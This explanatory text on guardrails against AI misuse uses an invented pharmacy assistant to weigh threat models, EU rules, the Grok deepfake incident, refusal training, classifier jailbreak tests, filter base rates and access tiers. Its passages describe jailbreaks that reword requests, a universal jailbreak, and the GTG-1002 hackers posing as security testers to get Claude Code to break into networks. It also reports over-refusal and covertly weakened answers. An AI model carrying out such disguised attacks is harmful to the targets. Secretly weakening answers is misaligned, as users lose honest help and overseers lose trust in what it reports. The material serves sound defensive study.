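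| A thief | To resell strong painkillers | Buys leaked passwords, tries hundreds of accounts and abandons any that resist | Change of delivery address | A code sent to the customer's phone |
| A prankster | To embarrass the chain with a screenshot of dangerous advice | Copies tricks from a forum and gives up after an evening | Free-text questions | The provider's training of the model to refuse |
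| A seller of fake remedies | To have the assistant recommend his product | Can hide text in a web page and will wait for weeks | Web pages that the assistant reads | None |

The column on skill and patience is the most useful for choosing a guardrail. A limit on attempts hinders the thief, who needs to try many accounts, but does little against the former partner, who has one target and may answer the security questions correctly the first time.

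The record of real misuse suggests that teams should picture an ordinary user rather than the skilled hacker they tend to imagine. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal and colleagues (2024) examined about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In most of them, people exploited easily accessible features that required little technical skill. Faking a real person's likeness was among the most common tactics.

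That study is now old, and it covered only what journalists had noticed. Newer data seem to support the same conclusion. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 43% of incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and that share does not include attacks on AI systems themselves. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not measure how much skill each misuse took. But even the Instagram takeovers, which were an attack on an AI system, needed only plain text prompts.

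Likelihood is much harder to use here. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces the AI Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the probability of abuse depends on what adversaries learn. The invented pharmacy's 200 abusive conversations a week could become 20,000 after one forum post explains a trick that works. It is better to rank abuses by how easy they are and by their worst plausible result. An abuse that lets someone with no skill do serious harm in a single message belongs in the top row, even if few people seem likely to try it.

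### What Article 9 and NIST ask for

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do much of this work. They must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse, add what they learn from monitoring after release, and take measures against the risks they find. This work must continue throughout the system's life, so a list that is never updated after launch would not be enough. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by providing technical information.

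These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as those in employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that other EU safety laws cover.

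It is unclear whether the invented assistant would count as high-risk. Taking repeat orders does not obviously match any of the listed uses, though advice on an individual's treatment might make the assistant part of a medical device. The Digital Omnibus's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health. The exclusion might not apply to a pharmacy assistant that can cancel insulin orders, because a mistaken cancellation could endanger a patient.

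The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, gives more detailed advice on abuse in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance that reached a second draft in January 2025. It advises developers to describe, before they build or release a model, who might misuse it, how, and how serious the result would be. They should then measure the risk, manage it before release and watch for misuse afterwards. NIST wrote the draft mainly for developers of large general-purpose models, with threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks in mind. A pharmacy can use the same method but will have to work out who might misuse its own system.

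### Grok's image editing on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X could alter a photograph of a real person by typing a short request to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which published the results on X. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in sexualised images to 31 December, after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs.

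The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH also estimated that about 65% of Grok's images sexualised men, women or children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites CCDH's estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH extrapolated from a sample rather than counting every image.

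Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a different method, used by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The group had Google's Gemini model label the images in 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Gemini found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of those images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

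These figures do not measure how many images were illegal. "Minimal attire" would include Musk's picture of himself, and a model's estimate of someone's age can easily be wrong. But two groups using different definitions both put the share above half, so this was a main use of the feature.

X's first responses left the feature unchanged. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* lists the removal of Grok's media tab first in its chronology. At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, when it limited access to paying subscribers. About a week later, X said it had blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothes.

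Removing the tab made the images harder to find but no harder to make, and a subscription fee only reduces the number of people who can make them. People could also get around the later changes, which did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is asking, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

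The European Commission opened its own case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks and submitted a report before deploying the relevant functions. The British investigation was still open when Ofcom (2026) published an update on 14 October, and the Commission had not reached a final decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

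### Would either list have shown the abuse?

A threat model would almost certainly have identified this misuse. The adversary is anyone with an account, the aim is to humiliate someone, and the method is a one-sentence request. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. The ranking suggested above would have put this row at the top. The danger was foreseeable, although no one could have predicted 200,000 images a day from the list, since the surge followed a post by the platform's owner.

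Hazard analysis is less certain to identify harm to the person in the photograph. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of "edit the photograph as requested" covers cases in which Grok fails to do what the user asked, but here Grok did what the user asked. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) would have worked better, provided the team counted harm to the person in the photograph as a loss. She may never have used Grok, so a list of effects on users alone would omit her.

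X had produced three annual risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item", on the ground that the company had controls for it. Vergnolle found that none of the three assessed Grok, the tool that would produce such material.

Vergnolle blames this partly on X's freedom to choose which services its reports covered. She argues that they should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. She also thinks the company removed guardrails, or never built them, for speed and edginess, and cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, a better list of likely harms might have changed little at X, except that the company could no longer claim it didn't know about them.

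### The EU ban on AI-made intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It is in the Digital Omnibus, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

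A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make this material. Releasing a general image generator also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including, according to the law's introductory text, foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

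In practice, this requires anyone who offers an image generator in the EU to complete one row of the threat model, whether or not the system is high-risk. A provider who never considered the abuse will struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

The ban may still miss much of what happened on X. The Digital Omnibus excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so the ban seems not to cover many bikini edits. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions fakes of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini among the pictures that caused the outrage. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

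Enforcement has started slowly. A German think tank found nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing sites still accessible on the first day, UA.News reports, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators the AI Act requires. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, criticises the new bans as rushed. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

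### What such lists miss

Some harms come from the response to an earlier effect, and Chin notes that the literature often neglects them. Suppose the invented assistant handles routine questions so well that the chain cuts its counter staff. Customers with difficult questions then wait longer for a pharmacist, even though no row about the assistant itself shows a problem. A team is more likely to anticipate this harm if it asks what the organisation will do once the system succeeds.

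Lists also treat events separately even though they may happen together. The pharmacy might accept that its stock system is sometimes an hour out of date, and that the assistant occasionally places an order twice. When both happen on the same day, the check for duplicate orders doesn't work. Teams can use STPA to find some of these combinations, but they can't go through them all. ISO 21448 allows for this by treating some dangerous conditions as unknown at release, to be found through testing and experience on the road.

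A list also goes out of date, so the invented pharmacy should review both lists when the provider changes the model, the assistant gets a new tool, or a new group of customers starts using it. Ofcom is asking X whether it reassessed the risk before making a significant change, and that is a good question for any deployer to ask before each update.

A team can list only the harms its members think of. Counter staff know how often customers ask about their pets, which engineers may not. Someone from a domestic-violence charity would immediately think of misuse by a former partner. Whoever rates the severity of each harm should not also be responsible for the launch date, because giving a "low" rating is the easiest way to avoid a delay.

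## Refusing and filtering harmful requests

The most direct guardrail against abuse is to train the model or use a filter to withhold the answer, or at least the dangerous part of it. Both methods rely on what people type, which is often the same for abusers and honest customers.

Someone might ask a pharmacy's AI assistant how to hide a crushed sleeping tablet in another person's food. The question could come from a woman whose father has dementia and spits out his tablets, or from a man who wants to drug somebody.

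### Refusal training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI taught earlier models such as o3 to refuse. OpenAI gave a model questions, each with the company's written policy on that subject, and told it to consult the policy before answering. A second model filtered out the answers that broke the policy. OpenAI trained the new model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it would learn to apply the rules from memory. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on many more questions, rewarding the model for correctly refusing or complying.

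Refusal training teaches a model to sort questions into those it should answer and those it should refuse, and the sorting depends heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 twice for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the question began with "Tell me how". *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later work on steering models towards constructive answers, also describes safety centred on refusal as potentially shallow and brittle. In the invented pharmacy example, the model might answer a poisoner who words his question well and refuse the worried daughter because she words hers badly.

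### Safe completions

OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, applies the safety test to the answer instead of the request. An answer is unsafe if it would make doing harm materially easier. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. If a user states a harmful aim, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

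During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. With invented scores, four answers to the question about the sleeping tablet might compare like this:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
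| Full instructions for hiding the tablet | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Warns that some tablets are unsafe to crush, and suggests asking a pharmacist about a liquid form | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| The same, with a hint about disguising the taste | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, a response that seriously breaches safety rules scores low no matter how helpful it is. A flat refusal also scores low, so training encourages the model to give whatever help it safely can.

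OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 questions from real ChatGPT traffic on sensitive subjects and had another model grade the answers. It trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use questions, whose answers can be used for good or harm, and about as safe on the rest. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use questions and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

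Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the two controlled models on questions about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusing model. The clearest gain was in helpfulness, where they favored the safe-completion model in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model in 30%.

GPT-5's remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious than o3's. On 620 questions related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

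These results are OpenAI's own and come from ordinary traffic, so they are weak evidence of how well the training withstands someone who spends days trying to get around it. In the controlled comparison, safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think most of the additional failures were less severe. Judging each answer separately also cannot stop someone who collects innocent-looking pieces of information over many conversations.

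### Obedience and misuse

Both kinds of training conflict with the aim of making models do what people ask. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that achieving this aim can itself raise the risk of misuse. The paper considers hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, such an AI may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and may take control from people. Developers therefore try to align it, which means getting it to try to do what its designers or users want. But an aligned AI will also carry out their malicious wishes. A would-be dictator, for example, needs an aligned AI because he can't rely on one that pursues its own aims.

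Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this trade-off is inevitable. They treat it as an empirical question, since how much one risk rises as the other falls depends on the circumstances and the method. They think some forms of alignment could in principle avoid adding to misuse, although many current techniques plausibly do add to it. To limit misuse, they suggest robustness, AI control (restraints meant to hold even if the AI works against its overseers) and especially good governance.

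They add that the same trade-off may exist for today's systems, with less at stake. If the hypothetical assistant does whatever the logged-in person says, it will cancel the epilepsy medicine whether the request comes from the patient or the former partner. The words "designers or users" suggest one way out for ordinary products, since a model that follows its provider closely can refuse a user. Refusal training aims for this, but it offers no protection against a provider with bad aims or a thief who steals the model.

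Safety training may also be weak against determined users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on a sample of prompts from people trying to break its safeguards. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, compared with about 14% for the ordinary version, which had safety training. The gap is probably small because the attackers had reworded their questions to get past the safeguards. Adding a classifier to screen the questions cut the figure to 2%, and adding a second to screen the answers cut it to 0.5%.

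### Building a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples, and real abuse is rare and unpleasant to collect. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples, in four steps:

1. Write down in plain language what is forbidden and what is allowed. Anthropic calls this list a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for the public, gives recipes for mustard as allowed and recipes for mustard gas as forbidden.
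2. Have a model without safety training write questions in every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Remove any accidental refusals.
3. Translate and reword the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known attacks.
4. Train the classifiers on the result, mixed with harmless conversations from contractors. Then set the score at which they block, so that they catch as many attacks as possible while false positives stay under a fixed limit.

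Adding examples from the list of allowed subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learned where the boundary lay and Anthropic could set a stricter threshold without more false positives. A pharmacy writing its own rules should therefore put as much effort into listing the questions customers may ask, such as the maximum daily dose on a leaflet, as into listing prohibited ones.

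One classifier checks the question, and another scores the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. In about 1.2% of attempted attacks, the answer already contained something harmful when the classifier stopped it.

### How well the first version worked

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and estimates that 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Each participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half of the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Unlike real attackers, the participants knew how the system was built and were told which answers had passed.

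Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single way of getting around the safeguards that works on nearly all the questions. Nine of the reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, although many of the best-scoring answers owed more to weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The software developer Simon Willison also objected to the goal, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues have an answer for weapons, which take many steps to make. They assume 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of success if the model helps fully, so the chance of completing all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the best attacker's results give only a 77% chance per step, the overall chance falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two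 in a million. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume, as this calculation does, that nobody can recover from a failed step. The calculation also doesn't apply to harms that need only one answer, so Willison's objection is stronger for a pharmacy.

Anthropic then built a less strict version of the classifiers, for chemical weapons only, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

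The average combines subjects with very different rates. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam set, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem may be that a small model can't follow advanced chemistry. On chemistry questions from ordinary users, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. For a pharmacy, whose customers often ask about chemicals, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 0.38%.

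In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The test drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The test was easier for attackers because an automatic grader told them when they had succeeded and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

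### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, address a weakness in the first version, which scored questions and answers separately. Some attacks got through because neither the question nor the answer looked harmful alone. The new classifier scores each answer together with its question. This takes more computation, so they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, that check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier.

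| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as retested | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| With a cheaper classifier in front | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| With a probe in front | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added compute is the best-supported result. The first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and the last version adds less than 1%.

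The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the old design's rate was only 0.073% in their own retest. Most of the apparent improvement must come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or traffic. The last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, between three and four would be expected, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

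Jailbreaking a model can also make its answers worse. Two of the jailbreaks lowered a Claude model's score on hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, so the answers an attacker gets may be poor. Cunningham and colleagues warn that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and much effort.

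### How many flags are right

A filter that catches 95% of abuse and wrongly flags only one honest conversation in 200 sounds good. At the invented pharmacy, it correctly flags 190 of the week's 200 abusive conversations. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,800, or about 5,000. Of some 5,190 flags, only 190 are right:

190 ÷ (190 + 4,999) = 3.7%

The cause is the base rate, meaning how common abuse is. When almost everyone is honest, wrongly flagging even a small share of honest people produces more flags than all the abusers do. Catching every abuser would hardly help, since only 200 of 5,199 flags, under 4%, would be correct. Reducing false positives helps far more. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of honest conversations, it makes about 500 wrong flags, and 27.5% of all flags are correct.

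The number of flags also affects who can check them. At two minutes each, pharmacists would need about 173 hours a week to check 5,190 flags, more than four full-time jobs. With the better filter, they would need 23 hours.

The share of flags that are correct can change even if the filter doesn't. In a week with 20,000 abusive conversations, about 80% of flags are correct if the filter still catches 95% of the abuse. That assumption is generous for the pharmacy, because a former partner who types "cancel my order" has written nothing that a content filter could identify as abuse.

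### When to block

Even when most flags are wrong, blocking can be the right choice. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged request is abuse, *H* the harm of helping an abuser, and *R* the harm of refusing an honest user. Answering the request risks an expected harm of *pH*. Blocking it risks (1 − *p*)*R*. Blocking is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* ÷ (*H* + *R*).

With the weaker filter, *p* is 3.7%. For a request that could help someone poison another person, the pharmacy might judge *H* to be 1,000 times *R*. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the pharmacy should block. For a prankster who wants an embarrassing screenshot, *H* might be only 10 times *R*. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so the pharmacy should answer. Blocking becomes the better choice when *H* is more than about 26 times *R*, because there are about 26 wrong flags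 for every right one.

Most of the difficulty is in estimating *H* and *R*. *H* is only the harm that the answer adds, so it is small if the abuser can find the same information on the leaflet. *R* can be large, as when a customer who may have injected too much insulin gets a refusal.

A deployer can also lower *R*, the harm of a refusal. If the assistant puts refused customers straight through to a pharmacist, *R* might fall to a fifth of its earlier value. In the prankster's case, *H* would then be 50 times *R* and the threshold would drop to about 2%. Since 3.7% is above that threshold, blocking would now be right. A safe completion has a similar effect, as long as the partial answer gives the abuser nothing useful.

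The rule can justify blocking everybody. Without a filter, the chance that a pharmacy conversation is abusive is 0.02%. If *H* were more than about 5,000 times *R*, even this small chance would exceed the threshold, and the pharmacy should not offer the function.

### Over-refusal

Anthropic made nearly that choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because misuse could be catastrophic and a better filter would have taken weeks or months. It sent blocked questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which lowers *R*. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, and about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular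 design still go to that model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier generally catches harmful content but did not report how much it misses.

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem, since repairing a weakness and exploiting it both start with looking for it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", within which the classifiers block requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past it, and a new classifier now blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so *H* was low in this case, and the blocking may have greatly inconvenienced honest programmers while adding little protection.

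It is unclear how much the filtering disrupted defenders' work. *False Positives*, a trade-press article, reports that words such as "vulnerable" or "unsafe" in a project's files could be enough for Fable 5 to block a request or switch models. The technology site Tech Jacks Solutions relays, from other outlets, an Anthropic figure that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a switch. That figure includes correct flags, and it is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to how often someone who works on security every day is affected. Defenders whose work suffers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but that takes time and excludes anyone who can't show credentials.

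A user may also trigger a filter without typing anything suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. The hypothetical assistant could therefore trigger a filter by opening a leaflet about strong painkillers.

Telling people about a block lets them rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, though abusers also learn that they need to try again. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". For a pharmacy, secrecy would be dangerous as well as unpopular, because a customer who receives a deliberately weakened answer may rely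 on it when taking her tablets. If she were refused instead, she would know that she still needed an answer.

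## Controlling access and stopping abusive accounts

A filter works only from the text of a conversation. The deployer often knows more, such as who holds the account, how long they have had it and what else they have asked for. It can use this knowledge before a conversation to decide which functions a user can access, and afterwards to find abusers and block them.

### Checking identity and age

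The harder an identity check is for an impostor to pass, the more protection it gives. At the invented pharmacy, the former partner can answer the security questions, but a code sent to the customer's phone stops him unless he can get hold of the phone. A passport scan would stop more people, including customers who need their tablets but have no passport.

The pharmacy can exclude fewer people by using stricter identity checks only for riskier actions. Anybody may ask what a medicine is for, a customer has to log in to see her orders, and she needs a fresh code to cancel one or change an address. If the pharmacy also sends a message to her old contact details after every change, she can undo any change she didn't make.

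Age is harder to check. Children can lie about their birthday, and asking for documents means collecting them from every adult too. A company can estimate age from how people use the service, but some of its guesses will be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's plans to use such predictions. ChatGPT gives, or will soon give, more guarded answers when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without those signs.

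If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses some detail about weapons, which matters little to most adults. Mistaking a teenager for an adult could be much worse, so it makes sense to treat users of uncertain age as under 18 and let adults correct the error. OpenAI is also restricting details of past mass attacks for users of every age, which doesn't require estimating anyone's age.

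### One model with different safeguards

Some providers now release one model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos, for people and organisations it has vetted.

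OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both loosens and tightens access, with a stricter setting for accounts it considers risky.

| Version | Who gets it | Advanced cyber work |
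|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Everyone | Blocked; on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users | Fewer blocks, with access for security specialists due some time after launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | General users | Not available |
| GPT-6 Astra, stricter setting | Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk | Not available, and the model refuses more borderline requests |
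| GPT-6 Astra, full access | A small group of testers, then more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue | Available |

Anthropic's classifiers triggered throughout its tests of Fable's cyber ability, so the work passed from Fable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker no more help than the older model does. That conclusion depends on the classifiers working, and Anthropic says bypassing them is extremely difficult but not impossible. Anthropic also lets users at every level look for flaws in source code, because defenders need to do that all the time.

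In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around the company's cyber rules, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An abuser can try again after a refusal, so a provider has good reason to tighten the rules for an account after the first few suspicious attempts.

Vetting doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Members of OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work are still forbidden to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Someone could also steal an honest member's password.

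The vetting also has to happen outside the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. At the invented pharmacy, a man who types that he is a district nurse should get access to a nurse's functions only if the pharmacy has recorded that role on his account.

### Whom the tiers exclude

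Astra's first testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. Fortune (2026) reports that a spokesperson described them as responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI chose those who most needed access.

Those left out probably include students, volunteers who maintain widely used software, and contractors who look after small clinics' computers. They may face the same attackers as a bank but have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to defensive security work and is looking for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This helps some volunteers, but not newcomers who have yet to build a record.

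Other users face more interruptions. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warns that they may stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

Anthropic has partly solved this problem with Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. All of Anthropic's Enterprise customers can use it without getting direct access to Mythos. A volunteer without an Enterprise contract still can't use it. The approach is useful for any deployer, though, because users often need only one function of a powerful system.

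### Models that anyone can download

Access tiers work only if the provider runs the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without an account, so the company can't vet them, review logs of their use or ban them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the best downloadable models about four months behind the best closed ones.

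If the lag is similar for cyberattacks, restricting Astra or Mythos keeps comparable abilities from most attackers for only a few months. This delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is the best argument for giving them access first. However, the lag for any one skill may differ considerably from the average.

Copying models could shorten the delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish downloadable models, of copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic competes with both companies, so its account needs independent confirmation.

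Downloadable models matter less for the invented pharmacy. A thief can ask one anything, but he still has to get into a customer's account to have her painkillers sent to him.

### From a log to a ban

By monitoring whole accounts, a deployer can add up clues that are too weak to act on separately. Suppose one account in 5,000 at the invented pharmacy is in an abuser's hands, and that late changes of delivery address are three times as common on those accounts as on honest ones. After one such change, the chance that an account is abusive is still only about 0.06%. If each change were independent evidence, ten of them would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance would be

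59,049 ÷ (59,049 + 4,999) = 92%

Assuming that the ten changes are independent overstates the evidence of abuse, because one honest explanation can account for all of them. For example, a carer who manages medicines for several relatives might change addresses every week. The calculation is a reason to review the account, and a person should do the review.

It also explains why abusers spread their work around. With one change on each of ten accounts, every account stays at 0.06%. The pharmacy has to connect the accounts before it can add up the evidence. It might work in this order:

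1. Log the actions on each account, with the time and the device. These records reveal illnesses, so few staff should be able to read them, and the pharmacy should delete them after a set period.
2. Link accounts that share a device, a payment card or a delivery address. Families and care homes share these too.
3. Have a trained person read the linked records and look for an innocent explanation.
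4. Respond in proportion. A warning may be enough for a prankster, while a thief should lose access at once.
5. Tell other companies what to look for, such as an address that receives stolen medicines, without passing on customers' health records.
6. Call the police if there is a crime or somebody is in danger.

The fourth step is more complicated when the abusive account has been stolen. If a thief orders painkillers through a woman's account and the pharmacy bans it, the ban barely affects him, but she loses her repeat orders. The pharmacy should end his session, reverse his changes and call her. Then it can block his device and the address he used.

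### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it.

The hackers chose the targets, and software they had built divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Security firms run such tests every day with their clients' permission. Neither Claude nor a filter could tell an attack from a test by reading a single request, because it doesn't show whether the network's owner has agreed.

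The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

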